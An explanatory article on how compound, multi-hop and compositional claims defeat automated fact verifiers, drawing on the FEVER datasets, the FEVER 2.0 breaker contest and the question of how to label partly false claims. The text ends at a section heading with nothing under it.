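# Multi-hop, conjunctive and compositional claims as a way to fool automated fact verifiers

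## How does an automated verifier work, and what makes a claim compound?

An automated fact verifier is a program that checks a written claim against evidence, which it either finds or is given, and returns a verdict. Most verifiers choose among three verdicts: supported, when the evidence backs the claim; refuted, when the evidence contradicts it; and not enough information, when the evidence does neither. Interest in verifiers grew because false statements spread online faster than human fact-checkers can deal with them, and because language models write fluent text that contains errors.

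People often make compound claims, which assert more than one checkable thing. Each checkable thing is a part, or conjunct. "The mayor closed two libraries and doubled her own salary" has two parts, and a reader who knows the first is true may accept the second without checking it. Automated verifiers get compound claims wrong more often than simple ones, partly because of how the programs work and partly because of the claims researchers trained them on.

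### One simple claim, three steps

*FEVER* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018) set out a three-step design, and *A Review on Fact Extraction and Verification* (Bekoulis, Papagiannopoulou and Deligiannis, 2020) found the same steps in most later systems. The claim "Murda Beatz's real name is Marshall Mathers," which *DeSePtion* (Hidey, Chakrabarty and colleagues, 2020) takes from the FEVER dataset, illustrates the design.

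The verifier begins with a document search. It compares the words of the claim with those of every Wikipedia page, gives rare words more weight, and keeps the closest pages (five, in the original system). "Murda" is a rare word, so the page on the record producer Murda Beatz ranks high. The page on the rapper Eminem, whose legal name is Marshall Mathers, may well come up too.

In the next step, sentence selection, the verifier scores each sentence on the five pages for its similarity to the claim and keeps the top five. One of these should be the opening sentence of the Murda Beatz page, which gives the producer's name as Shane Lee Lindstrom.

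In the last step, an entailment model receives the claim and the selected sentences and judges whether the sentences support the claim, contradict it or do neither. Since a person has one real name and the sentence gives a different one from the claim, the model should return "refuted". The claim doesn't mention Lindstrom, but the search still finds the right page because the claim names that page's subject.

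Each step works only with what the previous step kept, so later steps can't recover a sentence that an earlier one dropped. In the system that Thorne and colleagues built, the five retrieved pages contained complete evidence for 55.30% of the supported and refuted claims. After the system cut these pages down to five sentences, the figure was 44.22%. When the researchers gave the entailment model the correct sentences, it was right on 80.82% of claims. They also checked 961 of the full system's failures by hand. In 58.27% of these, the search had found no correct evidence, and in 13.84% the entailment model had misjudged suitable evidence.

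### What a language model changes

A language model can take over the last step or direct the whole procedure. In the simplest version, the program runs one search, puts the passages and the claim into a prompt, and has the model write a verdict. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) tested a verifier of this kind, with at most eight passages in the prompt. The model returned a verdict, a stance for each passage and a written justification. This design needs no entailment model trained on labelled claims, but its verdict can contradict its reasoning. For the FEVER claim that Labor Day is incapable of honouring what workers have contributed to the country, the model's reasoning was correct that the evidence refuted the claim, but its verdict field read "supported".

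The more elaborate version is an agent, a language model that searches in rounds. *FIRE* (Xie, Xing and colleagues, 2024) describes one. At each step, the model gives a final answer if it is confident and otherwise writes a new search query. The program adds the results to the evidence collected so far, and the model repeats the step until it answers or reaches a limit on searches, when it must answer with what it has. It may also answer without searching, from what it learned in training. Compared with earlier systems, which ran a fixed number of searches for every claim, FIRE performed slightly better and cut search costs by a factor of 16.5 on average.

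It is less clear whether searching in rounds also makes verdicts more accurate. Pavlíček and colleagues tested several such procedures on 293 claims and found no consistent gain over a single search, although the procedures made two to nine times as many model calls. They used one small model, and their sample was too small to detect a gain of a few points. In *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?*, Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) still treat retrieval followed by verification as the dominant design. Accuracy rose by 14 to 22 points when they replaced the retrieved evidence with gold evidence, which human annotators had marked as needed for the verdict.

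### A dataset of mostly simple claims

Researchers have trained and compared most classic verifiers on FEVER (Fact Extraction and VERification), a dataset of 185,445 claims. Annotators received a sentence from the introduction of a popular Wikipedia page and wrote claims containing "a single piece of information". They then altered these claims in set ways, by negating them, swapping one name or action for another, or making them more general or more specific. In a separate stage, annotators gave each claim one of the three verdicts and, for supported and refuted claims, marked the sentences that justified the verdict.

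The verdicts are relative to Wikipedia, so Thorne and colleagues avoided the words "true" and "false". They also told annotators to be cautious about refuting claims. "Shakira is Canadian" gets the label "not enough information", even though her Wikipedia page calls her a Colombian singer, because a person can hold two citizenships.

The instruction to write single facts kept the claims short, at an average of 9.4 tokens (a token is roughly a word). Hidey and colleagues report that on FEVER's development set, the portion researchers use for tuning, 83.18% of supported and refuted claims need only one piece of evidence and 89% need only one page. The 83.18% figure may describe the full dataset instead, because it adds up to exactly 100% with the 16.82% that Thorne and colleagues give for claims needing several sentences in FEVER as a whole. Either way, about five in six claims need only one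 piece of evidence.

A verifier trained on such material gets little practice at combining evidence, and its designers have little incentive to improve that skill. FEVER's test set has equal numbers of the three verdicts. If it has the same mix of simple and compound claims, a verifier that never combined two sentences could still get both the verdict and the evidence right for about 89% of the test set. *The Fact Extraction and VERification (FEVER) Shared Task* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018) reports that the best of the 23 teams in the first FEVER competition reached 64.21%, which left plenty of room to improve on simple claims alone.

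Hidey and colleagues report that an earlier model of theirs found the full evidence 86% of the time when one sentence was enough, 17% of the time when the claim needed two, and 3% when it needed three or more. Some decline is unavoidable because there is more to find, but if the model had an independent 86% chance of finding each sentence, it would have found both about 74% of the time.

### Conjunction, chain and composition

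Claims can be compound in different ways, illustrated here with an imaginary novelist, Inger Holt. According to her encyclopedia page, she was born in Bergen, Norway, in 1951, and her works include the novel *Tin Harbour*. A separate page on the novel lists her as its author and gives its year as 1979.

"Inger Holt was born in 1961 and wrote *Tin Harbour*" is a conjunction because it states two facts about one subject. Holt's page covers both, so the search is no harder than for a simple claim. The verdict is harder, because the page supports one part and contradicts the other. FEVER has a few claims of this form despite its instructions, and its annotator guidelines discuss "George Washington was a soldier, born in 1732."

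"The author of *Tin Harbour* was born in Portugal" is a chain. The claim does not name Holt, so a search on its words may return only the page on the novel and pages about Portugal. The verifier has to read the page on the novel to learn whose birthplace to look up. Searching in rounds is meant for this case, since the name found in one round can go into the next query.

Researchers usually measure such claims in hops. A hop is one document that must be found and used to check the claim, so the claim about Portugal is a two-hop claim. Jiang, Bordia and colleagues (2020), whose *HoVer* dataset has claims of up to four hops, add that an ideal multi-hop claim has at least one document that a search on the claim's own words will not reliably find. Not every two-hop claim meets this standard. FEVER's stock example of a claim that needs two pages is "The Rodney King riots took place in the most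 populous county in the USA", but the page on Los Angeles County contains the words "most populous county in the USA", so a single search could find both pages. "Claire Danes is wedded to an actor from England", also from FEVER, is a better example because it doesn't name her husband, Hugh Dancy, so a verifier has to find his page through hers.

"*Tin Harbour* came out before Inger Holt turned thirty" is a composition. The claim names the novel and the author, so both pages are easy to find. Neither page states the answer, which depends on how two facts relate. The novel came out in 1979 and Holt was born in 1951, so she was 28 at most. FEVER's guidelines include another example, "Colin Firth is a Gemini", for which the annotator has to compare Firth's birthday, 10 September, with the dates of the star sign, 21 May to 21 June.

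The three forms combine freely, even in an ordinary sentence. "The author of *Tin Harbour* was born in Norway and published the book before she turned thirty" is a conjunction of two parts. It is also a chain, because the author's name has to come from the page on the novel, and a composition, because the second part requires subtraction. Hidey and colleagues wrote a test claim that is nearly as dense, that the Indiana Territory's first governor was still alive when Indiana became a state. To check it, a verifier has to find that the governor was William Henry Harrison, that he died in 1841 and that Indiana became a state in 1816, then compare the two dates.

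### Three ways to keep score

Suppose a verifier has checked five claims about Holt. A 1 in the last three columns means that the claim earns the point.

| Claim | Right verdict | Verifier's verdict | Gold evidence found | Accuracy | Evidence recall | FEVER score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inger Holt wrote *Tin Harbour*. | supported | supported | all | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Inger Holt was born in 1961 and wrote *Tin Harbour*. | refuted | supported | all | 0 | 1 | 0 |
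| The author of *Tin Harbour* was born in Portugal. | refuted | refuted | one page of two | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| *Tin Harbour* came out before Inger Holt turned thirty. | supported | not enough information | one page of two | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Inger Holt dislikes sailing. | not enough information | not enough information | none exists | 1 | not counted | 1 |
| **Total** | | | | **3 of 5 (60%)** | **2 of 4 (50%)** | **2 of 5 (40%)** |

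Accuracy is the share of claims with the right verdict, regardless of the evidence. Evidence recall is the share of claims with gold evidence for which the search returned a complete set of that evidence; a partial set does not count. The FEVER score counts a claim only if the verdict is right and, unless the label is "not enough information", the search returned a complete set of gold evidence. *Robust Information Retrieval for False Claims with Distracting Entities* (2021) notes that the official scoring program typically expects five sentences per claim, which prevents a verifier from raising its recall by returning everything.

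The claim about Portugal shows why the distinction matters for compound claims. The verifier had no evidence of where Holt was born, so its "refuted" label was correct only by luck. The label still counts toward accuracy, but not toward the FEVER score.

The first FEVER competition produced extreme cases of both kinds. One entry labelled 57.32% of the claims correctly but had an evidence recall of 12.08%, and its FEVER score was 22.89%. Another had the highest recall, 86.07%, but labelled only 33.33% of the claims correctly. A program that always answered "not enough information" would get 33.33% on both accuracy and the FEVER score, so it would have beaten both entries on the FEVER score, the competition's main measure.

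### In what sense this is an attack

In research on verifiers, an attack is an input that makes the system return a wrong verdict. Liu, Abuadbba and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Automated Fact-Checking*, count multi-hop claims among the attacks that alter the claim itself, alongside misspellings and letters swapped for look-alikes from other alphabets. They require the altered claim to stay fluent and its label to stay correct, so that a failure reflects bad reasoning and not sensitivity to noise. Labeling a compound claim takes some care because every added part can change the correct verdict.

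Unlike most other attacks, compound claims need no trick wording, so filtering out odd characters or rewriting the sentence in plainer English does not solve the problem. The competitors who tried to break verifiers in 2019 deliberately wrote some compound claims, and a propagandist could do the same by attaching a false statement to a true one. But a reporter summarising a career or a politician comparing two budgets also writes compound claims, without thinking about verifiers. Hidey and colleagues call their test claims "realistic challenges" and put "attacks" in quotation marks, reasoning that professional fact-checkers often deal with claims that consist of several propositions.

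Intent still matters when interpreting failure rates. Someone trying to deceive a verifier can try twenty versions of a claim and publish the one that gets through, whereas claims that arise naturally haven't been selected this way. A verifier that fails on most claims written to break it may therefore do much better on the compound claims in a newspaper.

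## What happened when researchers first attacked verifiers with multi-part claims?

Researchers first attacked verifiers with compound claims on a large scale in 2019, in a contest called FEVER 2.0. "Builders" submitted verifiers trained on FEVER, "breakers" wrote claims to defeat them, and "fixers" then repaired the verifiers (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2019, *The Second Fact Extraction and VERification (FEVER2.0) Shared Task*). The breakers had eight targets, including the four best systems from the first competition. Each breaker team could submit up to 1,000 new claims, split equally among the three verdicts, and could test small batches on all eight systems beforehand. The organisers released half of the claims to the fixers and kept the other half as a hidden test set.

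### Potency

The contest scored each attack by its potency. To calculate it, the organisers ran every verifier on a team's claims, subtracted each verifier's FEVER score from one, and averaged the results:

potency = average over all verifiers of (1 − FEVER score)

If three verifiers have FEVER scores of 20%, 30% and 40% on a set of claims, the set has a potency of 70%.

A breaker could easily raise this number with garbled sentences or wrong labels, so the organisers checked the claims by hand and multiplied the potency by the share that were grammatical and correctly labelled. If they rejected a tenth of the claims in the example, the 70% would become 63%. Hidey and colleagues call the result "adjusted potency". Their own set had a potency of 68.51%, and the organisers accepted 81.44% of its claims, so its adjusted potency was 55.79%.

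Ordinary claims have some potency too, because verifiers make mistakes on them. In *Evaluating adversarial attacks against multiple fact verification systems*, Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues ran six verifiers on unaltered FEVER claims and measured a potency of 44.79%. Two of the six were weak baselines, so the comparison with the contest is rough, but an attack with a potency of 50% is clearly weak.

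### How the Columbia team made its claims

Hidey and colleagues submitted 1,000 claims. They classed 417 as multi-propositional, 313 as tests of reasoning about time, and 270 as tests of ambiguous names and changed wording.

A program wrote the conjunctions by finding two claims about the same subject in FEVER's development set and joining them with "and", as in "Janet Leigh was from New York and was an author." Leigh's Wikipedia page confirms that she was an author but doesn't mention New York, so the label is "not enough information". The program labelled a conjunction as refuted if either part was refuted and as supported only if both parts were. The resulting set contained no supported conjunctions, which matters for the results below.

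The team wrote the multi-hop claims by hand. They started from a FEVER claim whose evidence mentioned another person or thing with its own page, then added a detail from that page. For example, to "The Nice Guys is a 2016 action comedy film" they added "directed by a Danish screenwriter known for the film Lethal Weapon." Because the longer claim doesn't name the director, a verifier has to find Shane Black's name on the film's page, then check the added detail against Black's page.

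The team also wrote another 50 claims by hand, adding to each a phrase that nothing in Wikipedia could confirm or refute. For example, they inserted "born in Seattle" into the claim that the musician Duff McKagan is an American citizen. Every claim in this group has the label "not enough information", even when the evidence supports the rest of it. The team seems to have left these 50 out of the 417, since the counts for the separate types add up to 466.

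For the multi-hop temporal claims, the team searched Wikipedia for sentences that call someone "the first governor of" a place, or something similar, where the place has its own page. A team member then compared the dates on the two pages and described how they relate. This produced the claim that the Indiana Territory's first governor "lived long enough to see it become a state". That wording contains no dates, so a verifier must also infer that it needs to compare two.

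### Multi-hop claims did the most damage

The table gives the potency of each type against the contest's verifiers, with the number of claims in brackets.

| Type of claim | Supported | Refuted | Not enough information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conjunction | none | 55% (54) | 63% (75) |
| Multi-hop | 88% (100) | 93% (88) | 50% (99) |
| Unverifiable phrase added | none | none | 50% (50) |
| Multi-hop temporal | 98% (46) | 98% (5) | 29% (4) |

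Refuted conjunctions had a potency of 55%, only about ten points higher than unaltered FEVER claims. The average verifier earned the point on about one in ten multi-hop claims, whether supported or refuted, and on about one in fifty temporal claims. The 98% potency of refuted temporal claims is based on only five claims, but supported temporal claims had the same potency across 46.

Multi-hop claims were much less potent when the correct label was "not enough information", mostly because the FEVER score requires evidence only for supported and refuted claims. A verifier that finds nothing useful and always answers "not enough information" fails on every supported or refuted claim but still scores on all the rest without understanding them.

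Conjunctions break this pattern, with a higher potency for "not enough information" claims than for "refuted" ones. One page usually covers both parts, so requiring evidence makes the task only slightly harder. The page may also support one of the parts, as Leigh's does, which probably makes the verifier more likely to give a verdict when it should abstain.

### Two rival attacks

The Columbia set came second on adjusted potency. The winning set came from Niewiński, Pszona and Janicka (2019, *TMLab*), who adapted GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, to write most of their claims. They gave it sentences from two linked Wikipedia articles and a list of words to use, so that its output would mix facts from both. One of its sentences places the Polish city of Bydgoszcz in Portugal and then describes the farmland, lakes and forests around it.

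Two linguists labelled the generated claims independently and agreed on only 58.5% of them, so some were hard for people as well. Of the generated claims, 72.6% were refuted and 4.3% were supported. The contest required a balance of labels, so the team wrote 51 more claims by hand and submitted 155 in all. Their potency was 78.80%, or 66.83% after adjustment.

The generated claims contributed less to this result than the overall score suggests. In the breakdown by Thorne and colleagues, the eight verifiers averaged a FEVER score of 38.07% on 44 generated claims, almost the same as on Columbia's conjunctions (38.25%). The average was zero on the same team's nine paraphrased claims, which restated Wikipedia sentences in words borrowed from unrelated texts. The verifiers often gave the right verdict on these but never found the evidence.

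*FEVER Breaker's Run of Team NbAuzDrLqg* (Kim and Allan, 2019) describes 203 claims, 100 of them generated from a template. A typical template claim is "The area of Nerva, Spain is larger than the area of Madhya Pradesh." Wikipedia's page on Nerva places the town in the province of Huelva, and two other pages give the areas of Huelva (10,148 km²) and the Indian state of Madhya Pradesh (308,252 km²). The claim is false because Nerva is part of Huelva, which is smaller than Madhya Pradesh. Checking it requires all three facts, but the claim's wording leads to only two of them because it doesn't mention Huelva. The organisers accepted 38 of the template claims in the test set, and no verifier got both the verdict and the evidence right on any of them.

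The potency of the whole set was 79.66%, higher than that of the winning entry. But the organisers accepted only 64.71% of the claims, which lowered the adjusted potency to 51.54%. They accepted only 3 of the 20 claims built on Wikipedia sentences that call something "not clear".

Hidey and colleagues argue that their attack looks much stronger if it is judged only on their 200 or so most effective claims, about as many as each rival submitted. This comparison favours them because it selects their best types of claim after the results are known and compares them with the rivals' full entries. Kim and Allan's entry, for example, included 30 ordinary claims added only to balance the labels.

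### Failures of search and failures of judgement

A verifier loses the point whether it misses the evidence or misreads it, so a high potency doesn't show which error occurred. Hidey and colleagues separated the two errors by reporting accuracy and evidence recall for each type of claim. They used the half of their claims that the organisers had released to test both the verifier they had entered as builders and the repaired version they had entered as fixers.

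| Type of claim | Verifier | Accuracy | Evidence recall | FEVER score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conjunction | original | 16.95% | 92.0% | 16.95% |
| Conjunction | repaired | 40.68% | 92.0% | 40.68% |
| Multi-hop | original | 55.81% | 29.07% | 19.77% |
| Multi-hop | repaired | 33.72% | 45.35% | 17.44% |
| Unverifiable phrase added | original | 48.0% | not counted | 48.0% |
| Unverifiable phrase added | repaired | 80.0% | not counted | 80.0% |
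| Multi-hop temporal | original | 3.33% | 10.34% | 0.0% |
| Multi-hop temporal | repaired | 3.33% | 13.79% | 0.0% |

The original verifier nearly always found the evidence for conjunctions but got most of the verdicts wrong. The percentages fit a sample of 59 conjunctions, of which 25 were refuted and had gold evidence to find. The search found that evidence for 23 of the 25, but the verifier gave only 10 correct verdicts in the whole sample, so it misjudged at least 13 claims despite having the full evidence. The other 34 conjunctions were labelled "not enough information" and had no gold evidence to find. Failed searches can therefore explain at most 2 of the 49 errors.

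An accuracy of 17% is also far worse than guessing. A program that always answered "not enough information" would have been right on 34 of the 59 claims, and one that always answered "refuted" would have been right on 25. Hidey and colleagues don't report which wrong verdicts their verifier gave. The most likely is "supported", which was never correct in this sample. A verifier would give that verdict if it checked only one part of the claim.

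The original verifier had the opposite weakness on multi-hop claims. Its judgement was passable when it had the full evidence, but it usually didn't find it. It found complete evidence for only 29% of these claims, though 56% of its verdicts were right. These percentages fit a sample of 86 claims, all with gold evidence. The verifier had the full evidence for 25 of them and judged 17 of those correctly, or 68%. It gave the right verdict on 31 of the other 61, about as many as it would have by guessing at random between "supported" and "refuted".

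The averages for all eight verifiers on the hidden half of the Columbia claims show the same pattern. Thorne and colleagues report an accuracy of 42.50% and a FEVER score of 38.25% on 50 conjunctions, so verifiers that gave the right verdict on a conjunction usually had the right evidence too. On 130 multi-hop claims, accuracy was 51.64% and the FEVER score 31.54%, so about a fifth of the claims got the right verdict without the right evidence. Compared with these averages, the Columbia verifier was unusually poor at conjunctions.

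Both steps failed on multi-hop temporal claims. One such claim was that the most valuable player of the 1976 Canada Cup was born before the tournament was first held. The original verifier did not find the pages it needed. The repaired one found both the player's page (Bobby Orr, born in 1948) and the tournament's, but could not work out that 1948 came before 1976. In a sample of about 30 such claims, each version judged only one correctly.

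### More evidence, worse verdicts

Hidey and colleagues repaired their verifier by changing how it searches and how it judges. The new version picks five pages from a list of candidates one at a time, so each choice can depend on the pages already chosen. This matters for a claim such as "Honeymoon is a major-label record by Elizabeth Woolridge Grant", which uses the legal name of the singer Lana Del Rey. The original verifier retrieved the general page "Honeymoon", while the repaired one found the pages on the singer and her album.

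The repaired verifier picks sentences in the same way and gives a provisional verdict after each one. For the claim "Michelle Obama's husband was born in Kenya", it may first pick a sentence stating that Barack Obama was born in Hawaii. The provisional verdict should then be "not enough information", because nothing in that sentence links him to Michelle Obama. Once the verifier picks a second sentence showing that they are married, the verdict should change to "refuted" and stay there. The final verdict is an average of the provisional ones. The team also added hand-written rules for simple date comparisons.

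Recall on multi-hop claims rose from 29% to 45%, but accuracy fell from 56% to 34%. Both changes were statistically significant by the team's test, while the FEVER score barely changed. Of the 86 claims in the sample, the repaired verifier had the full evidence for 39, up from 25, but judged only 15 of those correctly, down from 17.

Hidey and colleagues suggest that the model may have learned a bias in the claims or in the mix of labels, instead of how claims relate to evidence. Such a model's verdict depends partly on the claim's wording or on how common each label was in training, and extra evidence does little to correct it. They did not test this explanation.

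The design of the repaired verifier suggests a more specific bias, toward answering "not enough information". In training, it learns to give that answer until the evidence is complete, which happens later for a multi-hop claim than for a simple one. When it averages its provisional verdicts, those early answers still count. This bias would lower accuracy on the multi-hop sample, where "not enough information" was never the right answer. It would raise accuracy on claims with an unverifiable phrase, where that answer was always right, and accuracy on those claims did rise from 48% to 80%. The bias could also explain much of the gain on conjunctions, over half of which had that label. This remains a guess without a count of the wrong verdicts.

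Liu and colleagues, reviewing this and later attacks, also observe that better retrieval does not guarantee better verdicts, especially on multi-hop claims and claims that blend several facts. The Columbia results are a clear example, but they come from small samples. In the multi-hop sample, one claim changes the percentages by more than a point, and recall for conjunctions would have been 88% instead of 92% if the search had missed one more claim.

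On all the attacks in the released half combined, including those of the other teams, the repair raised the FEVER score from 36.20% to 43.36%. Removing the date rules lowered the score by 1.45 points. Removing the new page selection as well lowered it by 3.5 points in total, mostly because recall fell by about 5 points. On the hidden test set, the repair raised the score from 32.92% to 36.61%.

### A single-hop verifier took first place

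A verifier called Papelo scored 37.31% on the hidden test, beating the system that had been rebuilt to combine evidence from several pages. Yet Papelo had the second-lowest score of the eight original entries on ordinary FEVER claims and, according to Hidey and colleagues, handled only single-hop claims.

Papelo's tendency to answer "not enough information" offers a partial explanation. In *Adversarial attacks against Fact Extraction and VERification*, Thorne and Vlachos (2019) had earlier tested Papelo on reworded FEVER claims and found that it mostly gave this answer, which raised its score on a balanced set. When they restricted the test to supported and refuted claims and added complicated negations, its FEVER score dropped by 37.58 points. The breakers in FEVER 2.0 had to submit balanced sets. If the claims the organisers accepted kept that balance, always answering "not enough information"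 would again have scored about 33%, higher than five of the eight original verifiers.

Later papers, including *Get Your Vitamin C! Robust Fact Verification with Contrastive Evidence* (2021), continued to use the contest's claims to test robustness. *ProoFVer* (2021) reached 82.79% accuracy on them, after training that included other claims from the same contest. This figure measures only whether the verdicts were correct and combines every type of attack, so it doesn't show whether verifiers had become better at finding the evidence for a multi-hop claim.

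## What is the right label when one part of a claim is false or cannot be checked?

Wrong labels make the results of a contest like FEVER 2.0 less reliable, because a verifier that reasons well still loses the point. The right label for a compound claim isn't always obvious, and even the winning team's two linguists disagreed on some. For plain conjunctions, though, researchers have a rule that covers every case.

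### The rule for conjunctions

Hidey and colleagues used this rule to label their conjunctions, and *LOREN* (Chen, Bao and colleagues, 2020) states it formally for a verifier that judges a claim phrase by phrase. A claim is refuted if the evidence refutes at least one part, and supported if the evidence supports every part. Otherwise, the label is "not enough information". A claim with two parts, A and B, has nine possible combinations of labels for its parts.

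| | B supported | B not enough information | B refuted |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A supported** | supported | not enough information | refuted |
| **A not enough information** | not enough information | not enough information | refuted |
| **A refuted** | refuted | refuted | refuted |

This is the same table as the one for "and" in the strong three-valued logic that the American logician Stephen Kleene introduced in 1938. His values were true, false and undefined. When a part is undefined, the whole takes a definite value only if it would have that value whether the part were true or false. Otherwise the whole is undefined. A false part makes the whole false regardless of the other part, so "refuted" takes priority over "not enough information". If one part is true, the whole takes the value of the other part.

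The rule extends to any number of parts. Take "Inger Holt was born in Bergen, wrote *Tin Harbour* and dislikes sailing." The imaginary novelist's encyclopedia page supports the first two parts and doesn't mention sailing, so the label is "not enough information". If the claim said she was born in Lisbon instead, the label would be "refuted", and the part about sailing wouldn't need to be checked. Some recent verifiers, such as *TRUST Agents* (2026), use a program to combine verdicts in much this way, with an "unknown" state for uncertain parts.

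The rule uses only the verdicts on the parts, so it can miss a connection between them. Suppose a newspaper reports that Holt was nominated for two prizes and won exactly one, without naming it. The claim that she won both is false. But the evidence doesn't show which one she won, so each part gets "not enough information", and the rule gives the whole claim the same label.

### Refuting takes one piece of evidence, supporting takes them all

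One false part is enough to refute a conjunction, but supporting it requires evidence for every part. *FactKG* (2023) is a dataset of claims to check against a database of linked facts. Its claim that a certain cruise line operated the ship AIDAstella and that Meyer Werft built it counts as supported only if the database contains both facts.

The gap widens as claims get longer. Suppose a search has an independent 80% chance of finding the evidence on each part. For a true claim with three parts, it finds all the evidence only 51% of the time. If all three parts are false, it finds at least one refutation 99% of the time. If only one part is false, the chance of finding a refutation is 80%, because only one piece of evidence can refute the claim. A verifier that misses that evidence should abstain, since it hasn't checked every part.

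Requiring support for every part of a claim considerably lowers the share of claims that can be labelled supported. For *WiCE*, Kamoi, Goyal and colleagues (2023) used a language model to split Wikipedia sentences into parts, three on average, and asked annotators whether the cited sources supported each part. In the development set, the sources fully supported 55.8% of the parts but only 33.0% of the whole sentences. If the parts were supported independently of one another, the second figure would be roughly 17%, so supported parts tend to occur together. These figures don't describe Wikipedia in general, because the researchers had removed the sentences that were easiest to confirm.

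In *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification*, Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues (2026) split 399 complex claims from Twitter rumours into 1,169 parts. About 20% of the claims (81) were false, but only about 8% of the parts (97) were, which is little more than one false part per false claim. The comparison is rough because the claim labels came from an older dataset and the team labelled the parts separately.

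### When a wrong detail does not refute the claim

In their work on HoVer, Jiang and colleagues give an example in which splitting a claim leads to the wrong label. The claim is "Christian Bale starred in a 2010 movie directed by an American director." The evidence is that Christopher Nolan, an English director, made *The Dark Knight* in 2010. Suppose a verifier also has evidence that Bale starred in that film. It might split the claim into "Bale starred in a 2010 movie" and "its director was American", find that the evidence supports the first part and contradicts the second, and label the claim "refuted".

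Jiang and colleagues argue that the right label is "not enough information", because Bale could have made another film that year with an American director. He did make one, *The Fighter* (2010), directed by the American David O. Russell, so "refuted" would have been factually wrong as well as unsupported by the evidence. The example has other flaws. *The Dark Knight* came out in 2008, and Nolan has both British and American citizenship. Calling him English doesn't rule out that he is American, by the standard FEVER's annotators applied to Shakira.

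The error comes from splitting the claim. "A 2010 movie" doesn't refer to any particular film. The claim is existential, meaning it asserts that at least one film fits the whole description. Once the verifier replaces "a 2010 movie" with *The Dark Knight*, it is checking a different claim. One suitable film is enough to support the original claim, but refuting it requires ruling out every film that Bale made in 2010.

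Splitting can also make an existential claim look better supported than it is. Bale may have starred in one 2010 film and an American may have directed another. A verifier that checks the two parts separately would find both true, even if no single film fits the whole description.

However, a claim that uses "a" instead of naming someone can sometimes be refuted. Hidey and colleagues' claim that *The Nice Guys* was "directed by a Danish screenwriter known for the film Lethal Weapon" has much the same grammar as the Bale claim. But the film's page names Shane Black as its director, so the description can only refer to him. If the evidence shows that Black isn't Danish, it refutes the claim.

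Under HoVer's guidelines, annotators therefore ask whether the claim could still be true given the evidence, and choose "not enough information" if it could. They may use common sense, such as the fact that a person has only one birthplace. In one HoVer claim, however, the actress Emilia Fox was educated at "Blandford Forum", while in the evidence she attended Bryanston School. Jiang and colleagues list this claim as ambiguous because she could have attended both.

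### When a description fits nobody

A claim can also be hard to label when a phrase beginning with "the" contains a false detail. In "The Lisbon-born author of *Tin Harbour* published it in 1979," the year is right, but the author was born in Bergen. Philosophers of language have disagreed about such sentences for over a century, and their theories lead to different labels.

Bertrand Russell argued in 1905 that a sentence of this kind asserts that exactly one person fits the description. Nobody does, so on his account the claim is false and the label should be "refuted". P. F. Strawson replied in 1950 that the speaker presupposes, or takes for granted, that such a person exists, rather than asserting it. In his view, when the presupposition fails, the sentence is neither true nor false, and none of the three usual labels means that. An annotator might settle for "not enough information",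 which is misleading because no further evidence would help.

Keith Donnellan pointed out in 1966 that people can also use a description just to pick someone out, and that this may work even if the description is wrong. Readers who know the book will understand that the claim is about Holt. They may accept the claim and correct the detail about Lisbon. The label that comes closest to this response is "supported".

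Russell's answer fits HoVer's test better, because the claim can't be true if Holt is the only author and was born in Bergen. The choice matters for HoVer because Jiang and colleagues made many of its claims longer by replacing names with descriptions. They also had annotators negate some claims to create new ones, but negating a refuted claim doesn't always produce a supported one. "The Lisbon-born author of *Tin Harbour* did not publish it in 1979" still presupposes a Lisbon-born author, so it is also false on its most natural reading.

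### How well annotators agreed

Five people labelled each HoVer claim that needed a judgement. Jiang and colleagues kept a claim only if at least three of the five chose the same label, and dropped 2,222 claims whose votes split two, two and one. They report a Fleiss' kappa of 0.63, where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. This figure appears to cover only the claims they kept, in which case agreement on the full set was lower.

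They then had another annotator label a sample of 100 claims. The new labels matched the majority on 63 claims, or 90 when the researchers treated "refuted" and "not enough information" as one label. So in 27 of the 37 mismatches, one side had chosen "refuted" and the other "not enough information". Annotators usually agreed on whether the evidence supported a claim, but they often disagreed on which of these two labels to give a claim it didn't support.

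Some of the disagreement came from the rule against outside knowledge rather than from how parts combine. Another ambiguous HoVer claim places two colleges in Pennsylvania, while the evidence places one in Vermont and the other in Illinois. To refute the claim, an annotator has to know that these are different states, and the guidelines forbid using that kind of outside knowledge.

Guidelines also differ on single facts. FEVER labels "Shakira is Canadian" as "not enough information". *AVeriTeC* (Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos, 2023) is a dataset of 4,568 claims that professional fact-checkers had examined. Its guidelines allow "refuted" for the same sentence, on the grounds that so much has been written about Shakira that a link to Canada would have turned up. The two datasets would therefore label "Shakira is Canadian and a singer" differently, even if both applied Kleene's rule correctly.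 When a second set of annotators labelled 100 AVeriTeC claims, agreement was 0.503 (Fleiss' kappa).

### What two labels hide

Jiang and colleagues responded by merging "refuted" and "not enough information" into "not supported". This makes the labels more reliable and suits their main purpose of testing the search for evidence across many documents. It also simplifies the rule for conjunctions, because eight of the nine cells in the table become "not supported".

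But the merged label covers both claims that the evidence contradicts and claims that nobody can check. A fact-checker would publish a correction of the first and keep looking for evidence on the second. Merging the labels also removes the difficulty in the Bale example, because a verifier that wrongly treats the claim as refuted gets the same score as one that identifies why it is still open.

Merging the labels also rewards failed searches more than FEVER's three labels do. A verifier that finds no evidence and answers "not supported" by default is marked correct even on claims it should have refuted. Always answering "not supported" gives 50% accuracy on HoVer's development set, where the two labels are equally common. Jiang and colleagues also report a stricter score that requires evidence from every relevant document, which would expose the failed search.

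*CoVer* (2026) also uses two labels but calls the negative one "refuted". The system labels a claim "supported" only if a final check confirms that the evidence directly establishes the claim's central point. It labels every other claim "refuted", even when the only evidence is a source that repeats a rumour. A reader would naturally take "refuted" to mean that the system had found evidence against the claim.

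### Labels for claims that are partly right

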